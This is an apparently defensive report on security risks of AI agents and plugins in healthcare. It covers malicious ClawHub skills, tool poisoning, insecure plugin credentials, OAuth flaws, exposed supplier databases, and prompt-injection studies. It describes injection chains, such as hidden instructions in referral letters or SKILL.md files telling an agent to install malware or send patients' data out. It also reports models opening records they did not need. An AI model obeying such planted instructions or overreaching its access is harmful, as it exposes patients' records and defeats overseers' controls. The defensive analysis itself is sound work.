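The Mac program appeared to be Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys, Telegram chats, files from the Desktop and Documents folders, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows program recorded keystrokes. Koi describes what the malware could steal but does not say how many victims there were. Cryptocurrency seems to have been the main target, though a thief who copies a clinician's Documents folder may also get patient letters.

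Six skills worked differently. Two were working tools for a betting market, but a hidden line in the search function gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. A supposed weather skill read the settings file, which holds the agent's keys, and sent the contents to an outside website. But the most common method was the fake prerequisite, which *MalSkillBench* (2026) finds in 607 of the 703 malicious ClawHub skills it classifies (86.3%).

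Other researchers reported different totals. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the security team Antiy CERT had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, and one account had published 677 of them. Koi's updated count on 16 February was 824. Some of the gap may come from duplicates, because attackers republish the same skill under new names. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which counts such copies separately, reports 76 malicious skills confirmed by hand, but there was not time to check everything the scanner flagged. The attack was also easy to repeat, because publishing on ClawHub required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old.

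### Flawed skills and malicious skills

Liu and colleagues analysed 31,132 skills from two other marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp, in December 2025 and found at least one of 14 risky patterns in 26.1% of them. People sometimes quote this alongside the much lower figures above, saying that 26% of skills have at least one security flaw, but the study's figure doesn't cover ClawHub.

Most of these skills need not be malicious. The 14 patterns include unpinned dependencies and unnecessarily broad permissions, which honest developers leave in by accident. Skills for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4%, largely because a legitimate testing tool does many of the things an attacker would. Liu and colleagues reported patterns that strongly suggest malice in 5.2% of skills, but they did not run the skills to check whether they were malicious.

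Several of the same researchers ran that check on a larger collection from the same two marketplaces in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They started with 98,380 skills and picked out 4,287 with suspicious text or code. They ran these in isolated containers stocked with fake credentials, and 762 did something that needed a closer look. They read through those and confirmed 157 as malicious, which is 0.16% of the collection and about thirty times lower than 5.2%. The 0.16% is a minimum, because each run had a limit of 60 seconds and the researchers did not run the other 94,093 skills. The true rate on those marketplaces at the time was probably between 0.16% and 5.2%, far below 26%.

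### What ClawHub changed

OpenClaw first responded in early February by letting users report skills, according to Secure Blink. It then arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to examine every skill published on ClawHub. According to The Hacker News (2026), ClawHub automatically approves skills with a benign result, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily, in case a clean one has changed. OpenClaw cautioned that a well-hidden prompt injection might get through.

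In June, ClawHub added a scanner from NVIDIA and a "skill card" for each listing. OpenClaw says the cards identify the publisher, what the skill can do and where it came from, and that ClawHub verifies these details rather than relying on the publisher's claims. However, Pandey and colleagues found no mention in ClawHub's documentation of a mandatory review before publication. Both accounts can be true if ClawHub scans skills only after they are published.

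Later scans found lower rates, including the one announced in June, for which the best account is Blockchain.News' *NVIDIA SkillSpector exposes scan gaps* (2026).

| Count | ClawHub skills examined | Skills counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, start of February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 malicious | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 malicious | About 7.7% |
| OpenClaw, as Blockchain.News reports, June 2026 | 67,453 | About 209 malicious | 0.31% |
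| Pandey and colleagues, July–August 2026 | Sample of 2,362 | 85 with any sign of a threat | 3.6% |

The number of malicious skills more than doubled during the first half of February, and their share fell only because the marketplace grew even faster. The share then fell much further, to 0.31% by June, and removing the known campaign must account for part of that drop. But agreement among the scanners behind the June figure was below 8.5%, so different scanners could have produced a very different figure.

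The share of malicious skills probably fell after February, though nobody has repeated Koi's audit with the same method. Pandey and colleagues' 3.6% doesn't mean that the problem came back in the summer, because they sampled skills of medium popularity and counted any sign of a threat. Across the two marketplaces, about a third of the skills with such a sign were hacking tools, which security testers also use. Their rate for ClawHub had been 6.3% before they added more listings, so it depends heavily on the sample.

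Scanning also missed some obvious attacks. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two of them, which a single account published in May, used the fake prerequisite from the original campaign. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other. A third skill hid its malicious command at the top of a text file, followed by 22 MB of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. JFrog had exposed that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

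### Instructions hidden in a plugin's description

When an AI application connects to an MCP server, it receives a list of tools with descriptions and passes the list to the model, which needs the descriptions to choose a tool. An attacker can add an instruction to a description, such as one telling the model to read a certain file and include its contents in the next request. Researchers call this form of prompt injection tool poisoning. The user may see only the tool's name. The attack can work even if the model never uses the poisoned tool, because the model reads the whole list. An early study cited in *Agent Skills in the Wild* found tool poisoning in 5.5% of MCP servers.

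Skills give an attacker more opportunity, because the whole SKILL.md file is a set of instructions to the model. If those instructions list malware as a prerequisite, an agent with permission to run commands may install it without involving the user. In their sandbox study, Liu and colleagues also looked for instructions hidden in comments or written in invisible characters, which a person reading the file would probably miss.

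Some of these attacks involve no malware. One of the five skills Unit 42 described, money-radar, was presented as an adviser on banks and brokerages. Its instructions made the agent download a list of products from the publisher's server before answering any financial question, and always use the referral links on that list. The publisher could change the recommendations without updating the skill. Someone could steer drug suggestions in a clinical skill the same way, and an antivirus program would not flag the file.

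The evidence on how often models obey such instructions is less precise than the counts of malicious skills. *SkillGate* (2026) cites experiments in which Schmotz and colleagues found coding agents broadly susceptible to several kinds of harmful instruction in skill files. Pandey and colleagues cite a test by Nöther and colleagues of 473 popular skills, most of which had at least one configuration that led to a malicious action. Nöther and colleagues deliberately searched for bad configurations, so their result is a worst case and not the rate in ordinary use. A hospital can't work out from either result how often its own model would obey a poisoned description. The vendor would have to test that model with the plugins it uses, and repeat the test after changing either.

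### Which defences would have worked

Reviewing plugins before listing them would have stopped most of the ClawHub campaign, because the 335 skills used nearly identical tactics and were harmful from the start. It would not have stopped postmark-mcp unless npm also reviewed updates. A reviewer comparing versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 could hardly have missed the new email address, but a scanner looking for known malware would have missed it, because an address is a normal setting in an email program. Koi caught it by looking for changes in behaviour. Human review is slow, however, and a marketplace with more than 67,000 skills can't have someone read every update.

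Pinning a version would have protected people who installed postmark-mcp in its first two days, but anyone who installed it later would have pinned the malicious code. The three-day waiting period that would have blocked both LiteLLM attacks would probably have been too short here, since Koi's report came about eight days after the malicious version was released. Pinning would have given almost no protection on ClawHub, because the campaign's skills did not need an update to become harmful, and attackers could change the program behind a download link without changing the skill. Legitimate skills are also exposed to changes in outside code. Pandey and colleagues found that 99% of the skills with outside dependencies had at least one without a fixed version.

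Package signing would have protected users of postmark-mcp only if they had checked who signed it, because the uploader could have used a valid key that wasn't Postmark's. Semgrep points out that using the genuine server from GitHub would have avoided the attack. Postmark has since published its plugin on npm as `@activecampaign/postmark-mcp`, under a prefix that belongs to its parent company and that outsiders can't use. On ClawHub, verified identities would have made it harder for twelve accounts to publish more than a thousand malicious skills.

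A sandbox would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which needed only the email text and the Postmark credential that users had given it. Blocking the uploader's domain on the company's network, as Snyk suggested, would not have stopped the copied emails either, because Postmark's servers sent them. A sandbox would have contained the ClawHub malware if the agent ran it inside the sandbox, but not if a user pasted the command into their own Terminal. The weather skill could still have read the agent's keys, which have to be inside the sandbox for the agent to work. A limit on outgoing connections would have kept it from sending them anywhere.

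Asking the user to approve each action would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the approval window would have shown the recipient, subject and text that the model had chosen, and the plugin added the blind copy afterwards. Postmark's current plugin labels each tool as read-only or destructive so that an application can ask for confirmation before risky actions. These labels help protect against a model's mistakes, but a dishonest developer can write false ones. An approval prompt would have given users of the ClawHub skills a chance to refuse a strange command, but many would probably have accepted it because the instructions had already told them that the skill needed the extra program.

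The most reliable check on an email plugin is one the plugin can't influence. A hospital could route outgoing messages through its own mail server and have that server reject any recipient, including one who is blind-copied, who isn't the patient or on an approved list. The first email from version 1.0.16 would then have failed, giving someone a reason to inspect the plugin.

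## Insecure plugin design and patient records

A plugin can expose patient records even if its developer is honest. Its design is insecure if it lacks the checks needed when a language model operates it. In the note-drafting tool, the LLM reads notes and letters that come partly from outsiders, then decides when to call the plugin and what to send it. Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026) conclude in their review, *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, that patient data leak less through the inner workings of models than through the way developers connect them to clinical work. This conclusion is their judgement, not a count of incidents.

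### Four common faults

Many plugins accept free text where a few fixed fields would do. A plugin that fetches medication lists, for example, might take a search condition written in SQL, a database language, and add it to its own query. The model is supposed to send a condition that matches one patient, but a condition that is true of every row returns the medication list of every patient in the hospital. A safer plugin accepts only a patient number, checks its format and writes the query itself. Settings sent as text carry a similar risk. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a plugin lets the model supply the connection details for a data store, and an attacker changes them to read someone else's data.

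A plugin may also fail to check which user is asking. Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorisation establishes what that person may do. A doctor can log in correctly, and the plugin then fetches any chart the model requests, whether or not the doctor treats that patient. Fixed fields don't prevent this, because another patient's number is also in the correct format.

Developers often give the plugin one account that can open every record. The record system then receives all requests under the same name, so it can't apply different rules to a cardiologist and a receptionist. Its access log is also less useful because it lists the plugin instead of the person who made the request.

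The last fault is acting on whatever another plugin returns. If a document-reading plugin returns a referral letter that contains an instruction, the model may follow it and call the records plugin, which receives what looks like an ordinary request from the doctor. In OWASP's example, an injected instruction makes a code-management plugin transfer a user's repositories to someone else and lock the user out. OWASP recommends asking a person to confirm sensitive actions, and using keys that show which plugin a request came through, so that the receiving system can distinguish it from one the user typed.

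### Login faults in ChatGPT plugins

The best-documented early cases involved flaws in how plugins gained access to accounts, rather than ways of tricking a model. In 2023 Salt Labs, the research team of a company that sells security for the interfaces between programs, examined ChatGPT's plugins. *Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites* (Carmel, 2024) describes three faults in how the plugins used OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one service access to their account at another without sharing the password. Once the person agrees, the browser carries a secret code from one service to the other, and anyone who presents the code gets access.

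ChatGPT accepted the code that authorises a plugin without properly checking that the user had started the installation. An attacker could begin installing a malicious plugin, stop before the last step and send the final link to someone else. If that person clicked the link, the plugin was installed on their account and could receive what they typed. The usual defence is a random value, called state, that a service creates at the start of the process and checks at the end. ChatGPT used a state value, but an attacker could guess it.

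PluginLab made software that handled logins for dozens of plugins. Its server issued a login code for any member number it received, without checking who had sent the request. The member number was the SHA-1 hash of the user's email address, so anyone who knew the address could calculate it. One affected plugin, AskTheCode, answered questions about code that users kept on GitHub. An attacker who knew a user's email address could read that user's private repositories without the user having to click anything.

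A plugin called Charts by Kesem AI sent its login codes to whatever web address the login link contained. An attacker could put their own address in the link and receive the code when someone clicked it. The remedy is to accept only the exact return address registered in advance. Carmel found other plugins that checked only the domain. Because the return addresses of different ChatGPT plugins were on the same domain, an attacker could still direct the code to a malicious plugin.

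Salt Labs reported the faults to OpenAI in July 2023 and to the other two companies in September, and published its findings in March 2024, after all three had fixed them. Salt Security (2024) reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the faults. By then OpenAI had introduced custom GPTs, which Carmel considers much safer than plugins, though TechTarget noted that some of the older plugins were still in use.

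None of the plugins Carmel names handled medical records. But if a records plugin had PluginLab's flaw, an outsider who knew a clinician's email address would get the same access as that clinician, and many hospitals publish those addresses.

### HiddenLayer's account of a certified medical scribe

An AI scribe turns a conversation between doctor and patient into a clinical note. HiddenLayer's *The Silent Global Breach* (2026) describes a series of faults in one such product. HiddenLayer sells AI security products and also reported the fake Privacy Filter on Hugging Face. In autumn 2025 one of its researchers noticed their own doctor using the scribe, and within two hours the company's team had worked out a complete attack. The scribe wrote notes for more than two million patients a week in several countries, in fields including primary care, cardiology, dentistry, mental health and emergency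 medicine.

An attacker hides an instruction in a referral letter, a diagnostic report or the metadata of a dental image, where the clinician won't notice it but the model will read it. The clinician imports the document as part of normal work, and no filter examines it. The vendor relied on a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) to keep the scribe to its task. According to HiddenLayer, the hidden text could easily override this prompt.

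At that point the attacker controls only what the model writes. The next component, a service that turns the model's text into PDF files, makes more serious damage possible. It accepted the text without checking it, and a flaw let an attacker use crafted content to read files on the server, retrieve environment variables and map the vendor's internal systems. The clinician would see a normal PDF, but the stolen data could leave in its metadata or an invisible layer, or through a webhook, an automatic message to an outside web address.

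HiddenLayer calls the PDF service a backend function, but the vendor had connected it to the model much like a carelessly designed plugin. The service took free text, acted on it and had far more access than it needed to produce a document.

According to the report, an attacker could have reached credentials for the vendor's Google and Amazon cloud accounts, database passwords, payment credentials, and keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's services. The attacker could also have reached connections to Epic, Veradigm and other record systems, records of every customer organisation, and all transcripts of doctor-patient conversations from the previous two weeks. At two million patients a week, the transcripts alone would cover about four million visits. HiddenLayer doesn't say how many hospital charts the record-system connections would have opened. As in the LiteLLM attacks, the stolen cloud credentials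 might also have let an attacker get past encryption at rest.

The vendor claimed on its website to comply with SOC 2, ISO 27001, HIPAA, the EU's GDPR, and Canadian federal and provincial privacy law. SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a company's controls, and ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security. The others are laws, and a company can claim to comply with them without a technical test. HiddenLayer says that none of these frameworks requires tests for prompt injection, checks on generated content before other software acts on it, or separation between the model and sensitive systems. In its view, they verify policies, documents and fixed settings, which an auditor can approve without testing how the scribe handles a malicious letter.

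This explains the model's part in the attack better than it explains the PDF service's. A document service that reveals server files has an ordinary software flaw, and keeping cloud keys where that service can read them is another. Specialists trying to break into the system in a thorough penetration test might have found both flaws without knowing anything about language models.

Nobody else appears to have confirmed the account publicly. HiddenLayer doesn't name the vendor, publish enough detail for others to repeat the attack, or say whether the vendor has fixed the flaw. Its report ends with an invitation to book a product demonstration. HiddenLayer calls the case a breach in the title, but the report describes what an attacker could do and includes no evidence of theft. The attack is plausible because every step uses a known kind of fault, but the list of exposed data depends on HiddenLayer's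 own account.

A test of the AI scribe Heidi supports only the claim about system prompts. The Otago Daily Times article *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise* reports that, after its system prompt was changed, Heidi called itself "Nexus" and offered diagnostic advice, which a scribe is not meant to give. About 1,250 doctors and front-line staff in New Zealand's emergency departments were using Heidi. The company said it had already made changes to prevent this, and it and Health New Zealand said the exercise revealed no patient data.

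### A scheduling plugin and a malicious referral letter

The number of records an injected instruction can reach depends mostly on the plugin's credential. A hospital with 200,000 patient records might use an assistant to handle referrals. It reads each letter, finds a free appointment through a scheduling plugin and sends the patient a confirmation.

Many record systems exchange data through the FHIR standard. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in a realistic record system, shows how much access a general FHIR connection can give. Its agents can read diagnoses, laboratory results, medication orders and clinical notes, and can create medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. The scheduling plugin only needs to read one referral and one patient's contact details, list the free times, and create one appointment.

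Suppose a letter contains a hidden instruction to look up patients who have HIV and send their names to an outside address. If the plugin uses a shared credential that can read every chart, all 200,000 records are at risk. At 50 charts per request and five seconds per request, copying them all would take 4,000 requests and about five and a half hours, so a limit on the number of requests would help. But an attacker who wants one well-known person's chart needs only a request or two.

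The hospital can issue narrower credentials through SMART on FHIR, a set of specifications for connecting applications to record systems. *FHIR-RAG-MEDS* (2025) describes a medical decision-support system that uses SMART on FHIR, with OAuth 2.0 to identify users and authorise access to patient data. The scheduling plugin could have the same access as the clerk using it, but if the clerk may open the cardiology clinic's 12,000 charts, the instruction in the letter could make the plugin open any of them. Alternatively, the plugin could receive a new token for each referral, valid for ten minutes and limited to one patient and the steps needed for booking.

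| Credential | Records at risk from one letter | What the instruction could read |
|---|---|---|
| Shared account for every chart | 200,000 | The full chart |
| The clerk's own rights | 12,000 | Whatever the clerk may read |
| Token for one patient and one purpose | 1 | Contact details and the referral |

The narrow token works only if the model doesn't choose the patient. If the plugin requests a token for any patient number the model supplies, the instruction can make the model go through all 200,000 numbers and get a valid token for each. The clerk therefore has to attach the letter to a patient before the model reads it, and the plugin's own code has to hold the token and reject any other patient number. The plugin should also return only the free times from the calendar, because a list of appointments with names would reveal who else is attending the clinic.

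An attacker who got malicious letters into 40 patients' referrals could still reach 40 partial records. Instructions hidden in the letters could also cause a booking at the wrong clinic, or add a sentence to the confirmation telling the patient to stop taking a medicine. A fixed confirmation message with blanks for the date, time and place, sent only to the address on record, would prevent the false advice and leave no room for stolen data.

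### How often injection succeeds in medical tests

The highest success rates come from *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, a study in *JAMA Network Open*. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. They ran each of their 12 scenarios three times per model with an injected instruction and three times without, for a total of 216 conversations. The instructions promoted unsuitable treatments, sometimes citing invented research. The injections succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), while the models gave such advice in only four of the 108 conversations without an injection. Two turns later, the bad advice persisted in 69.4% of the injected conversations.

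The researchers then tried to get three larger models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to recommend that a pregnant patient take thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. They succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts. Five attempts per model are too few to rank the models. The test also gave the attacker an unusually strong position by simulating malicious browser code that rewrote the patient's own message.

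*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that, in medical tasks, attacks in the user's prompt generally succeeded more often than attacks in documents or tool output. The 94.4% figure therefore probably overstates the danger from an instruction in a referral letter.

Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, tested an application much closer to a hospital plugin. It wrote medical reports from synthetic patient records, including reports on Covid-19 that drew on similar X-rays. In the original design, one agent had every tool, and the application built the model's prompts from copies of the data that a logged-in user could alter. Kearns redesigned it to use several agents, each with only the data and tools for its part of the job. The new version built the prompts on its server, and a policy file listed the tools that each agent could call.

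Kearns ran 500 attacks with five models, most of them small. Attacks that altered the user's request succeeded 59% of the time against the original design and were impossible against the new one. The other attacks put instructions in free-text fields of the record or in the notes attached to stored X-rays. Kearns tried these same attacks on both designs.

| What the attacker wanted | Attacks on each design | Success, original design | Success, redesign |
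|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis through a record field | 30 | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Change the diagnosis through X-ray notes | 50 | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Obtain data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Make the agent misuse a tool | 25 | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report with other text | 25 | 40.0% | 0% |

The combined success rate of attacks that aimed at something other than the diagnosis fell from 21.7% to 2.5%, and the redesigned application disclosed no patient record. Changing the diagnosis through a record field remained almost as easy as before. Limiting access would not be expected to prevent this, because an agent that writes reports must be able to read the record and state a diagnosis. Kearns measured the redesign as a whole, so the table can't show how much each control contributed. The table also covers a single application, and Kearns sorted the attacks by goal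 only after the experiment.

Images can also carry instructions. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* measured how many more lesions models missed with an added instruction than without one, so the result excludes mistakes they would have made anyway. Goh and colleagues report that injected text and images significantly reduced models' accuracy in detecting malignant lesions.

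Some agents also keep a memory of earlier requests, which an attacker may be able to corrupt just by asking questions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested this on health record agents whose memory already held six correct entries. When the agent retrieved ten memories for each question, the attack succeeded 38% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 27% with a small Llama model. When it retrieved three, the rates were 6% and zero. A hospital system would hold far more correct entries, which should make the attack harder.

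### Patient details that an assistant reads without needing them

An assistant may open more of a record than its task requires even without a hidden instruction. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) gave five models clinical questions answerable from anonymous data, such as whether a patient's diabetes was under control, and a tool that returned names, addresses and insurance numbers. The researchers planted unique false details in 100 synthetic records to detect when a detail reached the final answer. They varied the system prompt's privacy rules and the user's request, which in some versions told the model to ignore the rules or falsely claimed that someone had approved the access. The experiment included 374,000 trials, some of which did require identifying details.

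DeepSeek V4 Pro opened the identifying details unnecessarily in 24.4% of trials, Qwen3.6-Plus in 18.8% and GPT-OSS-120b in 10.5%, across the three ordinary system prompts, which ranged from no privacy rule to a strict policy. Under the strict policy, the rates fell to between 1.3% and 6.7%, but between 48% and 93% of the remaining unnecessary lookups, depending on the model, were not evident from the answer. A hospital that reviews only its assistant's answers would miss these lookups, so it needs to log every request to the record system.

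The researchers also checked each request before the tool ran. When Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed DeepSeek's requests, it let through no unnecessary lookups and blocked 0.57% of the necessary ones. A simple rule based on the type of task made no errors. Both results are best cases, because the reviewer and the rule used the same definition of a necessary lookup that the researchers used to label the tasks.

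### Better models and limited access

The same experiment offers the best evidence that better models could solve much of the problem. Claude Opus 4.8 made no unnecessary lookups in 14,000 trials, and GPT-5.5 made none under the two stronger privacy rules. But the pressure in those trials came from the user, and the experiment did not test instructions hidden in documents. Opus was also too cautious under one of the rules, skipping 15.4% of the lookups its tasks required.

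If a malicious letter has probability *p* of working and can then reach *N* records, it exposes at most *pN* records on average. With *p* at 10% and a shared credential that reaches 200,000 records, this limit is 20,000. Making the model a hundred times as resistant to hidden instructions would reduce it to 200. Keeping the same model but replacing the shared credential with a one-patient token would reduce it to 0.1.

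Attackers can also try again. If each letter independently has a probability *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* letters works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Even at *p* = 0.1%, an attacker who sent 500 different letters would have a 39% chance of opening every chart through the shared credential.

Kearns's logs show that access limits can work even when the model fails. In six attacks that had succeeded against the original design, the model again tried to make the call the attacker wanted, but the policy file blocked it. A better model also would not have fixed PluginLab's login server, which gave out codes without using a model.

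Limiting access may not make the assistant less useful. In Kearns's application, the share of accurate reports rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, though that was the effect of the whole redesign. Hospital clinicians will still sometimes urgently need a record that the plugin refuses to open. Lee, Banerjee and Lee recommend allowing overrides and recording who makes them, since people may otherwise look for a way around the controls.

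Hospitals therefore have strong reason to limit access whichever model they use. Limiting access does much less to keep what the assistant writes accurate, and a more resistant model would make a real difference there. Another option is to check the record's claims separately. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tests a checker that compares each interpretation in a record with the patient's observations and with medical knowledge. In one example, the checker accepts the statement that a detectable viral load puts a newborn at high risk and rejects the attacker's note. A false observation, such as an invented allergy, would probably be harder to catch because medical knowledge would not contradict it.

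Goh and colleagues propose an assistant that drafts discharge instructions and prepares changes to a patient's medicines, but can't update the medication list until a clinician approves them. The clinician needs to compare the draft with the original prescriptions and test results, because a summary by the same assistant could repeat an attacker's false claim.

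## Health records and chat data left readable by AI suppliers

Some AI suppliers have exposed patient data or private chats by leaving a database open to the internet, so outsiders could get the data without tricking a model. How much encryption would have helped depends on how outsiders could reach the data.

### The Serviceaide database

Serviceaide manages IT support for Catholic Health, a health system based in Buffalo, New York. According to Serviceaide's *Notice of Security Incident* (2025), a letter to patients dated 9 May 2025, patient information in a Catholic Health database was open to the public from 19 September to 5 November 2024. Serviceaide calls the exposure inadvertent but doesn't explain how it happened. The HIPAA Journal, a trade publication, reports that people could open the database without logging in and that it held data on 483,126 patients.

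Serviceaide learned of the exposure on 15 November, ten days after it says the exposure ended. Serviceaide doesn't explain in the letter what closed the database on 5 November. A contractor then reviewed the data to identify the people it concerned and delivered the results on 20 March. Serviceaide needed several more weeks to check the results and find addresses, so the letters are dated 175 days after the discovery.

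The exposed data may have included names, Social Security numbers, dates of birth, medical record numbers, prescriptions, insurance details, and usernames or email addresses with passwords. The company's website notice, kept in the AI Incident Database as *Serviceaide, Inc Notice of Data Security Event May 5, 2025* (2025), adds that the types of data varied by person. Neither notice explains why an IT support supplier held clinical information. Hospital staff may have included patient details in requests for help, but that is a guess.

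The investigation found no evidence that anyone had copied the data, though Serviceaide says it can't rule this out. Ruling it out requires a complete record of who queried the database and how much data each received, and the notices don't say whether Serviceaide had one. A later article in The HIPAA Journal says that an unauthorised third party had access to the company's network throughout the period, whereas the notices say only that the information was publicly available. The article also reports that patients' eleven class action lawsuits became a single case in a New York court.

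Becker's Hospital Review's *Agentic AI data breach exposes 483,000 New York health system patients* calls Serviceaide an agentic AI company, meaning it sells AI agents. The company's notices don't mention AI or suggest that a model caused the exposure. The case is still relevant because hospitals give AI suppliers the same kinds of data, and those suppliers can make the same mistake.

### Disk encryption and field encryption

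The database ran on Elasticsearch, software for storing and quickly searching large amounts of data. Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) warns that if an Elasticsearch server has no password or firewall, anyone who finds it can read, copy, change or delete everything. A login would have kept outsiders out of Serviceaide's database. The company could also have encrypted the disk or individual fields in each record, but its notices don't mention encryption, so it's unclear whether it did.

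Disk encryption would not have helped, because a running server has already unlocked its disk, as in the LiteLLM attacks. Elasticsearch therefore receives readable records and sends them to whoever made the query. Without a login requirement, an outsider can retrieve the same records as staff.

With field encryption, the supplier's application encrypts chosen fields, such as the Social Security number, before it sends a record to the database. The application gets the key from a separate system, and the database never has it. An outsider who queried Serviceaide's database would then have received scrambled values in those fields, and nobody can feasibly guess a modern 256-bit key.

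The main drawback of encrypting notes is that the database can't search their text. Elasticsearch finds a word quickly because it keeps a list of the records that contain each word, and it can't build a useful list from encrypted notes. A supplier that wants to search notes by keyword therefore has to leave the text readable to the database or do the searching elsewhere.

Exact matches are easier because the application can store a tag beside each encrypted number, computed as *t* = *H*(*k*, *x*), where *x* is the Social Security number, *k* is a secret key and *H* is a keyed hash function. To find a patient, the application recomputes the tag and looks up the matching record. A hash without a key would give little protection, because there are at most a billion nine-digit numbers, and a computer can hash them all within minutes and compare the results with the stored tags.

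Tags also reveal which records share a value. This matters little for a number that belongs to one person, but if a tenth of the patients had the same tag in a diagnosis field, an outsider might guess that it stood for a common condition such as high blood pressure.

Field encryption also doesn't stop an outsider from deleting records in an open database. An intruder could copy one patient's encrypted allergy list into another patient's record, where it would decrypt normally unless the application had tied each encrypted value to its record. A service should hash passwords instead of encrypting them, because it only needs to check them, not read them back. The hash should be slow to compute and include a different random value for each user. Serviceaide didn't say in its notices how it stored the passwords, so anyone who had used theirs elsewhere had good reason to change it.

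| What an outsider does | Disk encryption | Field encryption, key held elsewhere | TLS | Login requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steals the server's disk | Hides everything on it | Hides the encrypted fields | No effect | No effect |
| Queries an open database | No effect | Hides the encrypted fields | No effect | Blocks the query |
| Listens to traffic between the application and the database | No effect | Hides the encrypted fields | Hides the content | No effect |
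| Enters the application with a stolen password | No effect | No effect on data the account may read | No effect | Helps only if it demands further proof |

### DeepSeek's open database

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made the same kind of mistake with chat logs in January 2025, shortly after its chatbot became popular worldwide. The security company Wiz checked about 30 of DeepSeek's public internet addresses for running services and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password. The database used ClickHouse, which companies often use to store and analyse logs, and accepted commands typed into a web page.

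One table held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January. They included users' chats in plain text, internal details of DeepSeek's systems, and keys that let programs use its services. The number of conversations may be much smaller, since a single request can produce several entries. The logs could also have been exposed after they were recorded, so the 6 January date doesn't establish how long the database had been open.

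Outsiders had full control of the database, so they could have read, altered or deleted the logs. Wiz adds that, depending on the settings, they might also have been able to use a query to read passwords and other files on the server. Wiz didn't try this and only listed what was there. If the settings did allow it, keeping the key to any encrypted fields on that server would have been unsafe.

DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported the exposure. Fortune (2025) also says the database was open to the internet and required no password. Wiz doesn't report that anyone else had copied the data, but it had no way to know.

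Logs need different protection from patient records because a hospital has to keep its records, whereas a supplier can often leave the text of chats out of its logs and record only the time, the length and any error. Logs should never contain keys. If the vendor of the note-drafting tool began logging prompts to investigate faults, it would have to decide whether to keep their text. If it needed to, it could encrypt the text and delete it after a few days.

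Malwarebytes describes an open Elasticsearch server at Vyro AI, which makes chatbots and other AI apps. The server held 116 GB of logs, although it kept only two to seven days' worth at a time. In 2026, 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reported that Chat & Ask AI, an app with a claimed user base of more than 50 million, had exposed hundreds of millions of private messages, some about suicide. Such messages can be as sensitive as a medical record, although they usually aren't PHI.

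### What the DeepSeek iPhone app sent unencrypted

A week after Wiz's report, the mobile security company NowSecure (2025) reported that DeepSeek's iPhone app sent some data without TLS encryption when a user first opened it. Apple's system normally blocks unencrypted connections, but DeepSeek's developers had switched that protection off for the whole app.

The unencrypted requests registered the phone and fetched settings. One revealed the phone's language, operating system, other device details, and an identifier that appeared again in later requests. Another sent much more information about the device, although the app had encrypted part of it first.

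Krebs on Security (2025) explains that anyone with access to a network carrying this traffic could read it. That includes whoever runs the Wi-Fi in a café or hospital, the internet provider, and anyone who has broken into either one's equipment. On Wi-Fi without a password, it can also include other people in the room. NowSecure gives Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into US internet providers in 2024, as an example of an attacker with this access.

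NowSecure says that none of these details is highly risky on its own, but that together they can identify a person. Suppose one phone in 20 uses a certain language setting, one in 50 is a certain model and one in 10 runs a certain operating system version. If these traits are independent, only one phone in 10,000 has all three, which could be enough to pick out a single member of a hospital's staff. Real traits are partly linked, so the combination would be less rare than this.

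Someone who controls part of the network can also change unencrypted data in transit. An attacker could replace the settings the app requested, and the app would have no way to notice without TLS, which normally reveals such changes. NowSecure found that the app continued its start-up steps while researchers intercepted its traffic. NowSecure didn't demonstrate what an attacker could achieve with altered settings, so the practical danger is uncertain.

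The chats seem to have been better protected. NowSecure says companies risk exposing prompt data through the app, but every chat address in its report begins with "https", so those connections used TLS. A listener could still tell that a phone was using DeepSeek, and roughly when and how much, as with most encrypted traffic. In *DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses* (2025), the University of Waterloo warned its staff and students that the flaws exposed any data the app transmitted or stored, which is more than NowSecure's evidence shows.

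The app's own encryption was also weak. One function used Triple DES, an outdated method, with a key written into the program. The fixed key would have been a serious flaw even with a modern method, because every copy of the app contains it. Anyone can download the app, extract the key and decrypt what that function has encrypted on any user's phone.

The same function also left out the starting value that makes equal texts look different after encryption. In a common encryption mode, the first encrypted block is *E*(*P* ⊕ *V*), where *P* is the first block of text, *V* is the starting value and ⊕ combines the two bit by bit. *V* should be unpredictable and different each time. If it is always zero, the result is *E*(*P*), so two texts with the same first block also have the same first encrypted block, and an observer without the key can recognise repeated values.

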